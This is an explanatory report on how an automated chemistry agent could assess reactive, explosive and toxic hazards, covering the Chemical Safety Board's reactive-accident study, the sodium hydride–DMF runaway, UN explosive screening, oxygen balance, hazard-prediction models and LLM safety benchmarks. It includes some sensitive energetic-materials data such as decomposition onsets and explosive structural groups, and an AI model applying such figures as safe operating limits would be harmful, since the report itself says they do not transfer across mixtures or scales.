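Section 10 of a safety data sheet covers stability and reactivity, and includes a field for incompatible materials. A program can find this field easily because the section number is standard. But the field is free text and often names a family such as "strong oxidisers", so the program still needs something like the Worksheet's groups to decide which chemicals the supplier meant. Suppliers also vary in how much they include. Fujifilm Wako's sheet for sodium hydride lists only water as an incompatible material.

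### What 167 accidents showed about lists

The Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study is the best evidence on how well lists of dangerous chemicals work in practice. The Board searched more than 40 sources for serious accidents caused by uncontrolled reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. It found 167, and 48 of them killed a total of 108 people.

More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules did not cover. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule, meant to protect workers, listed 137 highly hazardous chemicals, 38 of them chosen because they had NFPA instability ratings of 3 or 4. The EPA rule, meant to protect the public, used a list based on toxicity and flammability and did not consider reactivity.

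The accidents were a poor match for the ratings:

| NFPA instability rating | Share of the 167 accidents |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 1 or 2 | 31% |
| 0 | 21% |
| No published rating | 36% |

OSHA had considered a proposal from labour unions to add every chemical with a rating of 1 or more. That would still have covered fewer than half of the accidents, as the table shows. The ratings do not cover most reactions between chemicals, yet 36% of the accidents came from incompatible chemicals and 35% from runaway reactions.

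Listing a chemical was also not enough to prevent an accident. Hydroxylamine was rated 3 and was on OSHA's list when a tank of it exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in February 1999, killing five people. The company was trying to make a 50% solution, but the last recorded concentration in the tank was 86%. Hydroxylamine can decompose explosively at about 85%, and an entry with only the chemical's name could not have shown that the tank had become more dangerous.

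The Board concluded that lists of chemicals are "an inadequate approach" to regulating reactive hazards, and that regulators and companies must also consider combinations and process conditions. This conclusion also applies to an agent whose rules are just a list of forbidden substances.

However, the Board also found that over 90% of the accidents involved reactive hazards already documented in literature available to the industry. Among the 37 accidents with some information about causes, only one involved a previously unknown hazard. The companies the Board surveyed generally did not use the Worksheet, Bretherick's or similar tools. These findings are encouraging for an agent, which can search the literature before every experiment.

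The 90% figure may overstate how many accidents such a search would have prevented, because the investigators already knew which reaction had gone wrong and therefore what to look for. An agent has to find the warning beforehand, among many irrelevant ones. The Board also found that companies did not usually share detailed test results, such as the temperature at which a mixture becomes unstable. A planner could therefore often learn that a hazard existed without learning which conditions were safe.

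The study also left out laboratories. Its accidents involved factories and bulk storage, where people tend to use well-known chemicals. The documented share would probably be lower for an agent that keeps making new compounds. Only a quarter of the accidents happened in chemical reactors, while many happened in tanks, drums, mixers and dryers. This pattern may also hold in laboratories, so an agent should check what it adds to a waste bottle as carefully as what it adds to a flask.

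The Board recommended that OSHA and the EPA extend their rules to combinations of chemicals and process conditions. New Jersey extended its accident prevention rules to reactive chemicals in 2003. OSHA invited comments on the subject in 2013 and held a public meeting in 2022, but by then, twenty years after the study, it had not changed its rule.

Voluntary guidance has developed faster. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, published a guide to managing reactive hazards in 2003 and has managed the Worksheet since its fourth version. OSHA's *Chemical Reactivity Hazards* recommends the Worksheet to employers. CAMEO's sheets for sodium hydride and DMF show no entry for either on OSHA's process safety list.

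### Sodium hydride and DMF, source by source

Suppliers' hazard codes don't cover the combination either. American Elements' *Sodium Hydride* lists H228 (flammable solid), which the Japanese record lacked, along with H260 and H314 (severe burns). For DMF, Thomas Scientific gives the same five codes as Labbox. A program could collect all eight codes and still have no basis for keeping the two chemicals apart.

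CAMEO's sheet on sodium hydride cites a 1982 report about DMF and a 1966 report of explosions with a related solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO). Even so, the mixtures remain common in published research. *Chemists continue to forget safety concerns about sodium hydride* (Stuart, 2019) relays yearly counts from *Chemical & Engineering News* of papers that used sodium hydride in DMF, DMSO or dimethylacetamide (DMAc). Between 2014 and 2018, *Organic Letters* published 38 to 62 such papers a year, the *Journal of Organic Chemistry* 28 to 46, and the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* 67 to 94. An agent that copied its procedures from good journals would regularly use these mixtures.

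Chemists still use sodium hydride in DMF partly because it usually works. *Specific solvent issues with the SNAr reaction*, a guide for drug chemists from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, notes that many small experiments with the mixture go ahead without incident. It also warns that the mixture can decompose and release enough heat to cause a loss of control and possibly an explosion. A successful small experiment is weak evidence that a larger one will be safe, because a larger batch loses heat more slowly.

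The clearest published measurements are for DMSO. DowDuPont's *Potential explosion hazards with using DMSO and DMF in chemical reactions* describes a test on 4.55 grams of DMSO with sodium hydride and mineral oil in an accelerating rate calorimeter, which warms a small sealed sample in steps and pauses at each step to detect whether it has started to heat itself. After two small releases of heat, a large one began at 56.8 °C. Sheng and Yang report that a mixture of this composition detonated at around 90 °C.

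The danger can build slowly. The University of Iowa's *Safety Minute* (2023), which summarizes the same research, reports that the first release of heat lasted almost nine hours, while the pressure in the cell rose from 129 to 1,289 pounds per square inch. The agent in Toronto worked for slightly less than those nine hours without a message from its researcher.

An agent planning to heat sodium hydride in DMF could look for a warning in several places. CAMEO Chemicals has a sheet for each of the two chemicals and another for sodium hydride's reactive group, *Metal Hydrides, Metal Alkyls, Metal Aryls, and Silanes*. The table compares these sheets with the other sources.

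| Source | What it contains about the combination |
|---|---|
| Hazard codes for either chemical | Nothing |
| NFPA instability ratings | Nothing (sodium hydride is rated 2 and DMF 0) |
| Reactivity alerts, CAMEO sheet for sodium hydride | Nothing about DMF, only flammability, reducing power and water |
| Free text, same sheet | The reaction with DMF "runs away" when heated |
| Reactivity alerts, CAMEO sheet for DMF | "None" |
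| Free text, same sheet | A warning about hydrides, with two others as examples |
| CAMEO sheet for the hydride group | Acids, alcohols, amines and aldehydes, but not amides such as DMF |
| Section 10, Fujifilm Wako | Water only |
| ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable | A warning about explosion, and advice to avoid the combination |

The warning is in the free text, not in the fields that software can read most easily. A program that read only the alerts would allow the plan. One that searched DMF's sheet for the exact words "sodium hydride" would also miss the warning, because the sheet names sodium borohydride and lithium aluminium hydride instead. A language model could probably read both passages correctly, but neither gives a temperature at which the mixture becomes dangerous.

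The matrix has a different weakness here, because a single entry has to cover every metal hydride with every amide or imide. DMF is an amide, and CAMEO Chemicals' *Amides and Imides* counts 310 datasheets in that group. An entry that warns of a hazard flags sodium hydride in DMF, but it also flags the reduction of amides with lithium aluminium hydride, which is a textbook method. Without the warning, the matrix misses the runaway reaction between sodium hydride and DMF.

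Records for similar solvents may also be less complete. The CAMEO Chemicals sheet *N,N-Dimethyl Acetamide Solution (40% or Less)* doesn't mention hydrides, although Sheng and Yang include DMAc among the dangerous solvents. The sheet describes a dilute solution but uses the same CAS number as the pure solvent, so a program that searched by number could treat the lack of a warning as applying to pure DMAc.

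The Roundtable's guide gives the broader rule that sodium and potassium hydrides should not be used with any dipolar aprotic solvent. These solvents, which include DMF, DMSO and DMAc, are strongly polar and do not readily give up a hydrogen ion. CAMEO has no group for them because it sorts chemicals by structure, and DMSO, unlike DMF and DMAc, is not an amide. A laboratory that wanted its agent to follow the rule would have to write its own list of these solvents. The rule would block many procedures that have worked at small scale, but the loss would be modest because chemists can often use THF instead.

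The operators would need more evidence to allow the mixture below a set temperature. The 56.8 °C figure was measured for DMSO, at one concentration and in one kind of instrument, so they could not use it as the limit for DMF. They would need to test their own mixture and set the limit some margin below the temperature at which it first heated itself, because a large flask can undergo thermal runaway at a temperature where a small sample does not.

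## What can be inferred about a compound that nobody has tested?

Operators who want to heat sodium hydride in DMF can buy both chemicals and test the mixture first, but they can't test a new intermediate until the agent makes some. Before that, the agent has only the structure it drew when it planned the synthesis. Software can estimate some hazards from a structure in a fraction of a second, and chemists can learn much more once a few milligrams exist.

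### Structural alerts

A structural alert is a group of atoms that chemists associate with a particular hazard. The nitro group in TNT is an alert for explosiveness, partly because a weak bond holds it to the rest of the molecule. In *Differential Learning for Robust Prediction of Thermal Stability with Application to Energetic Materials*, Davis, Ullberg and colleagues (2026) calculated bond strengths for a set of energetic molecules and found that the bonds to nitro groups were clearly weaker than the other common types.

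The United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019) describes the tests behind the GHS's physical hazard classes. Its seventh edition gives examples of groups that may indicate explosive properties in organic materials:

| Structural feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Some carbon–carbon multiple bonds | Acetylenes, 1,2-dienes |
| Metal bonded to carbon or nitrogen | Grignard reagents, organolithium compounds |
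| Neighbouring nitrogen atoms | Azides, hydrazines, diazonium salts |
| Neighbouring oxygen atoms | Peroxides, ozonides |
| Nitrogen bonded to oxygen | Nitro compounds, nitrates, N-oxides |
| Halogen bonded to nitrogen or oxygen | Chloramines, perchlorates |

An eighth edition has since replaced it, with amendments from October 2025 (UNECE's *Amendments to part I* (2025)).

A match with the table is only a reason for suspicion. Ethinylestradiol, for example, matches because it contains an acetylene group, yet it is the hormone in many contraceptive pills. The lack of a match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the table lists only examples. A program that treated the table as complete would be making the closed-world assumption again.

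The way chemists draw a molecule can also hide an alert. If sodium hydride removes a hydrogen ion from a nitrogen atom, the resulting sodium salt arguably belongs in the table's row on metals. But chemists often draw such a salt as two separate ions, so a program that searches for a bond between a metal and nitrogen will miss it.

### The UN screening procedure

The United Nations manual uses these alerts as the first step of a screening procedure. It is meant for new substances that might be explosive, and it shows when the full set of explosives tests is unnecessary. For a single organic substance, it works like this:

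1. Look for chemical groups associated with explosive properties. If there are none, stop.
2. If the groups include oxygen, calculate the oxygen balance. If it is below −200, stop.
3. Measure the energy the substance releases on decomposing and the temperature at which this starts. If the energy is below 500 joules per gram, or the temperature is 500 °C or above, stop.
4. Otherwise, begin the full classification procedure for explosives.

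Even in step 4, a tester can skip the detonation tests if the decomposition energy is below 800 joules per gram. The thresholds include a safety margin, so a substance that leaves the procedure early should also be able to pass the full tests. A mixture that contains a known explosive goes straight to step 4.

An agent's software can do the first two steps before anyone makes the compound. According to OSHA, a chemical screened out at either step "is not classified as explosive" under US law. The agent could therefore record some new compounds as "assessed and not classified" for explosiveness, citing the screening as the source.

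Self-reactive substances have a separate screen with a longer list of alerts, which adds epoxides, sulphonyl halides and olefins, among others. Olefins are so common that many ordinary compounds will need a measurement. A substance with an alert can still skip the classification tests if its decomposition energy or package temperature puts it outside the class.

Programmers should check which version of the rules they copy. REACH Online's *Additional Classification Considerations* reproduces an EU text that exempts a substance if its energy is below 500 joules per gram *and* decomposition begins below 500 °C. Read literally, this means that a substance with 400 joules per gram that begins to decompose at 520 °C would need testing, although the UN procedure exempts it. Few organic compounds survive to 520 °C, so the difference will rarely matter.

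More importantly, the procedure applies only to substances and to stable, uniform mixtures. Sodium hydride reacts with DMF, so their mixture is not stable and the screen cannot clear it.

### Oxygen balance

Oxygen balance compares the oxygen in a molecule with the amount it would need to burn completely to carbon dioxide and water. For a molecule with x carbon, y hydrogen and z oxygen atoms, it is

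oxygen balance = −1600 × (2x + y/2 − z) / molecular weight

The expression in brackets is the number of missing oxygen atoms. Each oxygen atom has a mass of 16, and multiplying by 100 turns the result into a percentage of the compound's mass. A balance of zero means the molecule contains exactly enough oxygen to burn completely. Many explosives work by combining fuel and oxidiser in one molecule, so chemists have long used a balance near zero as a warning.

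Formic acid, the irritant in ant stings, shows how misleading that warning can be. Its formula is CH₂O₂ and its molecular weight is 46.02, so it lacks one oxygen atom:

−1600 × (2 + 1 − 2) / 46.02 ≈ −35%

The traditional hazard bands class any compound with an oxygen balance between about −120% and +80% as a high hazard. Formic acid is well inside that range, and its balance is closer to zero than TNT's, which is −74%. But it is not an explosive, and OSHA's *FORMIC ACID* gives it a reactivity rating of 0. The oxygen balance formula is based on the number of each kind of atom, not on how the atoms are bonded. In formic acid, the oxygen is already bonded to carbon and hydrogen, so the molecule has little energy left to release. The UN procedure avoids this false alarm because formic acid has no alert and is screened out at step 1.

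Oxygen balance can also miss explosives. *The Oxygen Balance for Thermal Hazards Assessment*, by the process safety consultancy ioMosaic, lists azides among substances that can react vigorously or explode when heated. An azide group consists only of nitrogen and releases energy without any oxygen, so a molecule with an azide on a carbon skeleton can have a balance far below −200 and still be dangerous. Step 2 therefore applies only to groups that include oxygen, and a program that omitted this condition could clear such a molecule.

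Oxygen balance is more useful for comparing compounds already known to be energetic. Davis and colleagues trained a model to rank such compounds by thermal stability, and the difference in oxygen balance influenced the rankings more than any other single property. Compounds with a balance near zero tended to be less stable.

### What a few milligrams can show

Step 3 requires a sample and an instrument, usually a differential scanning calorimeter. The calorimeter heats a few milligrams of the sample at a steady rate and records the heat flowing in or out. The onset temperature is the temperature at which the instrument first detects heat from decomposition. The decomposition energy is the total heat released divided by the mass of the sample.

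The energy a compound releases indicates how severe a runaway reaction could be. An organic liquid typically needs about 2 joules to warm one gram by 1 °C, so a compound that releases 500 joules per gram heats up by about 250 °C if no heat escapes. A compound just under the threshold in step 3 can therefore still boil a solvent or burst a sealed vessel, even though it is not an explosive.

A compound can decompose below its measured onset temperature too slowly for the instrument to detect, so the onset is not a safe limit. Singh, Acheson and colleagues, in *Abstracts of the 2024 50th Annual NATAS Conference*, report that the sample container, sample mass and heating rate can change both the measured onset and energy. They propose standard instructions for the UN screen, which would help an agent compare results from different laboratories.

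Chemists also use the two measurements to predict whether a compound is sensitive to shock or can propagate an explosion. The best-known formulas for this are the Yoshida correlations, from 1987:

shock sensitivity = log(Q) − 0.72 × log(T − 25) − 0.98

explosive propagation = log(Q) − 0.38 × log(T − 25) − 1.67

Q is the decomposition energy in calories per gram and T is the onset temperature in °C. A positive result is a warning. A compound that releases 800 joules (191 calories) per gram from 200 °C scores −0.31 for shock sensitivity and −0.24 for propagation, so neither result is a warning. The drug company Pfizer uses a stricter version that reduces the weight on temperature by a quarter. With that version, the same compound scores +0.09 for shock sensitivity, which is a warning, and −0.03 for propagation.

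Yoshida's test and Pfizer's version of it can disagree in ordinary drug chemistry. *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* describes two candidate salts for a step towards a cancer drug. One, an iodide, released little energy. The other, a dinitrobenzoate, passed Yoshida's test for shock sensitivity but failed Pfizer's. The most worrying result was for 3,5-dinitrobenzoic acid, which could form if the second salt decomposed. It failed Yoshida's test for impact sensitivity and counted as a possible propagating explosive under both versions. An agent that checked only its intended product would have missed this compound.

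The correlations are predictions. Yoshida developed them for pure substances, but chemists sometimes apply them to mixtures or publish the results without a confirming test. If a compound fails a correlation, that is a good reason to stop and test it directly, while a pass needs more caution, especially when the score is close to zero.

### Predicting thermal hazards by machine learning

If software could predict a compound's calorimetry results from its structure, an agent could check every compound before making it. Andriani's 2024 review, *Evaluating the thermal stability of chemicals and systems*, still treated machine learning as one of the field's future directions. Two groups published detailed error figures for such predictions in 2026.

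In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on large numbers of artificial data tables. It makes predictions for a new problem by reading the known examples, without further training. Their decomposition temperature data covered 565 energetic compounds. On the test set from an earlier study, TabPFN's average error was about 38 °C, against 41 °C for the previous best model.

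The root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, was higher, at about 49 °C when the model was tested on each part of the data in turn. Guessing the average for every compound would have given an error of about 89 °C, so the model removed a little under half of it. Suppose the model predicts that a new compound will decompose at 130 °C, and the agent plans to heat it to 80 °C. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 15% chance that the compound's true decomposition temperature is below 80 °C.

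For impact sensitivity, the best model's estimate of the energy of the blow needed to set off a compound was typically off by a factor of about 1.9. The data covered only 516 compounds with 1,533 measurements, nearly a third of which were for a single explosive.

Davis and colleagues found an average error of 48.9 °C when they predicted decomposition temperatures directly. Predictions were less accurate at the extremes, which is a problem for safety because the least stable compounds have the lowest decomposition temperatures. They attribute much of the error to the data, which would limit how much a better model could improve accuracy. Different laboratories had used different heating rates and definitions, often without recording them.

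Models trained to compare two compounds gave more useful results. The best one identified the more stable compound 87% of the time, and was almost always right when the two temperatures differed by more than 250 °C. An agent could use such a model to choose between two routes to the same product, but the ranking alone would not be enough to fill in T_max, the temperature limit in the rule about self-reactive substances.

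### Predicting toxicity

Toxicity is hard to measure with only a few milligrams of a compound, because the standard tests use animals and take days to years. Toxicologists therefore often use read-across, which estimates an untested compound's hazard from data on similar tested compounds. For example, if three close relatives of a new ester irritate the skin, the new ester probably does too. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a formula, fitted to data on tested compounds, that estimates toxicity from numerical properties of a molecule, such as its size and how well it dissolves in fat.

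A large validation study tested RASAR, an automated combination of the two. *The Exposome*, a review by some of RASAR's developers, explains how it works. For each chemical, the software finds the most similar chemical known to have the hazard and the most similar one known not to have it. It collects 74 properties for each of the three chemicals, including results for other hazards, and uses these 222 numbers to estimate the probability that the original chemical has the hazard.

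The developers compared the predictions with existing classifications based on animal tests. They covered the six most used tests, with up to 48,000 chemicals for a single test. They also measured how often a repeated animal test agreed with the first. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports the accuracy and sensitivity in the table, and the specificity follows from them:

| | Repeated animal test | Software |
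|---|---|---|
| Toxic substances correctly identified (sensitivity) | 69% | 89% |
| Non-toxic substances correctly identified (specificity) | About 93% | About 85% |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 81% | 87% |

When animal tests were repeated, they missed nearly a third of the substances that had tested positive before. The software missed 11% but raised about twice as many false alarms. That is usually a good trade-off for a safety check.

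The animal tests in this comparison were also the standard of correctness, so the software's score measures how well it agrees with them, not how well it predicts effects in people. The developers worked with the testing company UL and founded a company around the method, so they had an interest in the result. The chemicals had already been tested, and many were probably chemically similar to others in the data.

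*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reports that RASAR now covers nine types of animal test and that Australia's new chemicals legislation includes it. But its predictions of GHS categories had not been validated. An agent could use RASAR to predict whether a compound is likely to be toxic if swallowed, but would have less justification for using it to apply a rule that treats Category 3 differently from Category 4.

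More recent work relies less on structure alone. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, a review from December 2025, compares new guidance from the European Food Safety Authority with ECHA's framework and other good practice. It reports that chemicals with similar effects on cells or genes often have more similar toxicity than chemicals grouped only by structure. Using this evidence makes read-across more reliable, but it comes from cell tests, so an agent can't get it from a drawing of the compound.

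Another approach asks how small an exposure has to be before an unknown toxicity stops mattering. Toxicologists derived the threshold of toxicological concern from several hundred tested chemicals, which they sorted by structure into three groups. In the group with the most suspicious structures, 95% of the chemicals had no observed effect in animals at 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. For a 60-kilogram person, with a hundredfold safety margin, this gives

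0.15 × 60 / 100 = 0.09 milligrams a day

The daily limit drops from 0.09 milligrams to 0.00015 milligrams for compounds with an alert for DNA damage. The method excludes a few especially potent families of compounds. It was designed mainly for traces in food, so it doesn't directly cover skin contact or inhaled dust. It also needs an estimate of exposure. One gram of a new compound is about 11,000 times the 0.09-milligram limit, so whether exposure stays below that limit depends almost entirely on how well the equipment contains the compound.

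### Compounds too new to predict

Each of these methods works best on compounds similar to those used to develop it. The range of compounds on which a method has been shown to be reliable is its applicability domain. The United Nations manual clearly defines this domain for calculating the flash points of mixtures, using conditions that a program can check. A calculated flash point may replace a measured one if the calculated value is at least 5 °C above the relevant limit. The method is valid for mixtures of up to six volatile components, such as hydrocarbons, alcohols and water, but not yet for mixtures containing halogenated or sulphurous compounds.

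For a single new molecule, software usually measures how similar it is to the tested ones. A common measure is the Tanimoto coefficient, which RASAR also uses:

similarity = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of structural features in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. The result is 0 if the molecules share no features and 1 if their features are identical. The same measure can also be used to retrieve similar hazardous molecules for a language model to consider.

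Suppose a new compound has five features: a benzene ring, a chlorine atom, an ester, an amine and an ether. The database contains two compounds with results for skin irritation:

| Tested compound | Features | Shared | Similarity | Irritant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benzene ring, chlorine, ester, amine | 4 | 4 / (5 + 4 − 4) = 0.80 | Yes |
| B | Benzene ring, ester, alcohol | 2 | 2 / (5 + 3 − 2) = 0.33 | No |

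If the laboratory requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the software predicts from A that the new compound is an irritant. If A were not in the database, the closest compound would be B. A program with no domain check would predict "not an irritant" from B, even though B shares only two features with the new compound, while one with the check would return "unknown", which the three-valued rules can handle.

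Two molecules can be highly similar overall and still pose different hazards. Real programs compare hundreds of features, and two molecules with 120 features each might share 114 of them, which gives a similarity of 0.90. If one of the few differences is an azide in place of a chlorine atom, the two may have similar effects on skin but very different explosive properties. A domain check on the whole molecule could still pass the compound, so the software should search for structural alerts separately.

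The published error figures are also a poor guide to how accurate predictions are for unusual compounds, especially the most novel ones. Glomsrud and colleagues divided their compounds at random into training and test sets, so a test compound often had close relatives in the training set. The error would probably be larger for a new family of compounds. Nearly all the compounds in their decomposition temperature data were energetic, so the figures don't show how the model would perform on a typical drug intermediate.

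### The cost of a missed hazard

The same error rate can be acceptable for one hazard and not for another. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 new compounds, of which 100 irritate the skin and ten can explode. A method that detects 89% of each would miss 11 irritants and about one explosive. The missed irritants might cause a few rashes, most of which gloves would prevent, but someone could lose a hand if the missed explosive went off.

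A simple calculation shows how much certainty each hazard requires. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the hazard > cost of the precaution / cost of a missed hazard

If gloves cost $1 and a rash costs $20, the gloves are worthwhile once the chance of irritation is above 5%. If a calorimetry test costs $200 and a serious injury costs $2 million, the test is worthwhile once the chance of injury is above 0.01%. These amounts are invented, but realistic ones would show a similar gap.

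Current predictors can help with a threshold of 5%, but not with one of 0.01%. If a method makes no dangerous errors on n compounds, its true rate of such errors is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 compounds with no dangerous errors. The 565 compounds with decomposition temperatures could at best show that it is below about 0.5%, and only if the method made no dangerous errors on them and they were similar to the new compound. A prediction about explosiveness can therefore justify extra precautions, but it is rarely reliable enough to justify relaxing the usual ones.

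### The explosion at Texas Tech

In some accidents, the researchers already knew that a new compound was dangerous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes a detonation on 7 January 2010 in which a graduate student lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. His research group was making new energetic compounds for a government programme on detecting explosives, and the compound that detonated contained chemical groups from two rows of the UN table of alerts. A structural screen would have flagged the compound but given the students no new information.

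The injured student and a colleague made about 10 grams of the compound, roughly 100 times the limit set by the two professors in charge, without consulting them. The professors had told only some students about the 100-milligram limit, and only in conversation. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit, and they thought that 200 to 300 milligrams was acceptable. The two students who made the 10 grams had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way.

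The researchers made the large batch because they needed enough for every test and worried that separate batches might differ. By the Board's figures, a calorimetry run needed about 2 milligrams, but an impact test used 15 to 20 milligrams per blow. Glomsrud and colleagues say a full impact test typically takes 25 or 30 blows, which would use about 375 to 600 milligrams. The measurements that would have revealed the danger therefore needed more material than the limit allowed in one batch. An agent instructed to characterise its compounds thoroughly would have the same reason to make more.

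The students had little written guidance to follow. The university had based its safety plan on OSHA's laboratory standard, which mainly covers harm from exposure and does not require laboratories to evaluate physical hazards. The plan required written procedures for substances that cause cancer, mutations or birth defects, but not for explosives. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no comprehensive guidance on evaluating hazards in research laboratories, although industry had detailed manuals. In October 2011, it recommended that the American Chemical Society write such guidance (*CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident*, 2011). The society published a guide in 2015.

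The group had also had a warning a few years earlier, when another student confused the units and made 30 grams of a known energetic material. A professor noticed at a group meeting, which the student who was later injured attended, and divided the material into smaller portions. Nobody reported the mistake outside the research groups.

After the explosion, a review board for the whole programme recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, based on US Navy guidelines under which this amount could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors would not accept that risk and chose 50 milligrams. Software can enforce either limit before a robot weighs out the first reagent. But no measurement of the compound could have settled which limit to choose, because the two groups differed in how much injury they would tolerate.

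## Can a language model's own knowledge replace the lookup?

Software can enforce a 50-milligram limit only if it can tell which compounds the limit applies to. A database or a dedicated predictor can supply that information, but many agents already contain a possible substitute. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, including chemistry papers, safety data sheets and accident reports, so an operator could skip the database and prompt the model for each compound's hazards. The wider question is the title of a 2025 article in *ACS Chemical Health & Safety*: *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Act as Virtual Safety Officers?*

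A language model accepts almost any name or structure and nearly always produces an answer, which is convenient but risky. If nobody has assessed a compound, the model may still return a plausible list of H-codes, whereas a database returns nothing.

### Hazard codes with and without records

*MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict hazards from a molecule's structure, first alone and then with records of similar molecules. The records came from MolSafeKG, a knowledge graph of 83,925 molecules built for the study. It links the molecules to their functional groups, to 434 structural alerts and to their recorded hazards. The hazards consist of 68 GHS hazard statements and eight kinds of toxicity that matter in drug development, such as liver damage.

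Xu and colleagues say ECHA identified 42,275 of the molecules as hazardous. The harmonised list contains far fewer, so most of these hazard codes probably come from suppliers' unverified notifications.

For each new molecule, the software retrieves the most similar molecules in the graph (ten in the published examples), much as in read-across. It then gives the language model the new structure along with the retrieved structures and their recorded hazards, and the model predicts the new molecule's hazards.

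To simulate unfamiliar chemistry, Xu and colleagues divided the molecules into five groups by scaffold, the framework of rings at a molecule's core, so that no scaffold appeared in more than one group. They built the graph from four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. This is harder than a random split because the graph contains no molecule with the same core as the one being tested.

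They scored the GHS predictions with a measure abbreviated JSC, presumably the Jaccard similarity coefficient. It is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on either:

- Recorded: H302, H315, H319
- Predicted: H315, H319, H335

Together, the lists contain four distinct codes and share two of them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A perfect prediction scores 1. The table shows some of the results.

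| Method | Physical hazards | Health hazards | Environmental hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.371 | 0.198 | 0.174 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.199 |
| o4-mini alone | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.162 |
| Retrieved records, no language model | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o with records | 0.647 | 0.708 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with records | 0.707 | 0.771 | 0.725 |
| o4-mini with records | 0.703 | 0.764 | 0.724 |
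| 3MTox, a specialised toxicity predictor | 0.696 | 0.758 | 0.718 |

None of the three models came close to replacing the records. OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest on physical and health hazards, scored below 0.5 in every category until it had the records.

The models also did poorly on some yes-or-no questions about toxicity. In the data on respiratory toxicity, 64% of the molecules were toxic, so a program that always answered "toxic" would have scored 64%. Qwen3-plus, the best of the five language models tested, scored about 60% on its own. The o4-mini model scored 43% on its own and 84% with the records.

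### Where the improvement comes from

Most of the improvement came from the records themselves. Averaged over the three kinds of GHS hazard, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.31 alone and 0.73 with the records. The records scored 0.70 without a language model, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain. On health and environmental hazards, GPT-4o with the records scored lower than the records alone. 3MTox, designed specifically for toxicity prediction, almost matched the best combinations without using a general-purpose language model.

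One published example shows how little the language model may add. For the new molecule, 4-bromopentan-1-ol (a small alcohol with a bromine atom), DeepSeek-V3 predicted irritation of the skin (H315), eyes (H319) and airways (H335). Those are also the only three codes that more than half of the ten retrieved molecules have, so a program that counted codes would have given the same answer.

DeepSeek-V3 also produced an explanation, which Xu and colleagues consider an advantage over ordinary predictors. But the explanation reports no evidence of toxicity by mouth, even though five of the ten retrieved molecules have the hazard code H302, "Harmful if swallowed". A chemist who read only the explanation would not have known about those five molecules.

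In a second example, DeepSeek-V3 predicted that dapsone, a leprosy drug, can cause cancer, partly because it has two aromatic amine groups and a non-carcinogenic relative has only one. However, none of the carcinogenic relatives it cited has two either. The retrieved records also contradict each other. The painkiller metamizole appears twice, as a bare ion marked non-carcinogenic and as the ion's hydrated sodium salt marked carcinogenic. Sodium and water can hardly explain the difference, and reasoning about structure can't show which label is right.

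The predictions weren't fully repeatable. Xu and colleagues ran the same prompt five times and counted a result as stable if at least four predictions agreed. For health hazards, 17% of molecules failed this test, even with the records. A safety rule based on such predictions could allow a step on one run and block it on the next. A database can also contain errors, but it returns the same classification until someone changes the entry.

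### What a good score can hide

The Jaccard score gives every code the same weight. Suppose a substance is recorded as "Fatal if swallowed" (H300) and "Causes skin irritation" (H315). A model scores 0.5 if it predicts only one of these hazards, whichever one it is. An operator needs to know how often a method misses each serious hazard, which an average over all the codes doesn't show.

Xu and colleagues also combine a molecule's hazards into a single severity score. They assign each H-code a level h from 1 to 5, find the molecule's highest level, h_max, and calculate

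total = Σ h / (1 + h_max − h)

The formula is meant to give the most severe hazards the greatest influence, but an agent that chose the molecule with the lower total could choose the lethal one. A molecule whose only hazard is "Fatal if swallowed", at level 5, scores 5. A molecule that is harmful if swallowed, if inhaled and in contact with skin has three hazards at level 3, so it scores 9.

A more basic problem is that the graph seems to contain no equivalent of "assessed and not classified", which makes it hard for an agent to rule out a hazard. The toxicity data include compounds with negative results, but the GHS codes come from compounds already identified as hazardous. In the 4-bromopentan-1-ol example, all ten retrieved molecules have health hazard codes. The retrieved evidence will therefore tend to suggest some hazard whatever the molecule is.

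This may have affected the benchmark's main application, testing 28 programs that design new molecules. The average health hazard scores of their designs ranged from 7.92 to 10.24, while the known hazardous molecules in the graph averaged 8.38. Xu and colleagues conclude that the programs produce many hazardous molecules. That could be true, but a method that compares every design with hazardous compounds would probably give harmless designs high scores too.

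Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on known hazardous molecules and may miss new mechanisms of toxicity. The scaffold split only partly tests for this. It removes molecules that share a test molecule's core, but the test molecule can still have a familiar nitro group or epoxide. A compound that is toxic through an unknown mechanism would be outside the method's applicability domain, but the retrieval step would still return ten neighbours for it.

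### Names, numbers and exam questions

MolSafeEval may underestimate what the models can do alone, because it gives them structures, while data sheets and accident reports mostly use names. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how well models convert between the two, using a chemical emergency benchmark based on 1,035 hazardous materials from the guidebook for American firefighters and other first responders. On 100 of these materials, GPT-4o was right 92.4% of the time when converting one structural notation or formula into another, but only 68.0% of the time when the task involved everyday names or the numbers used in transport. A model could therefore have learned a compound's hazards from a data sheet and still fail to connect them with its structure.

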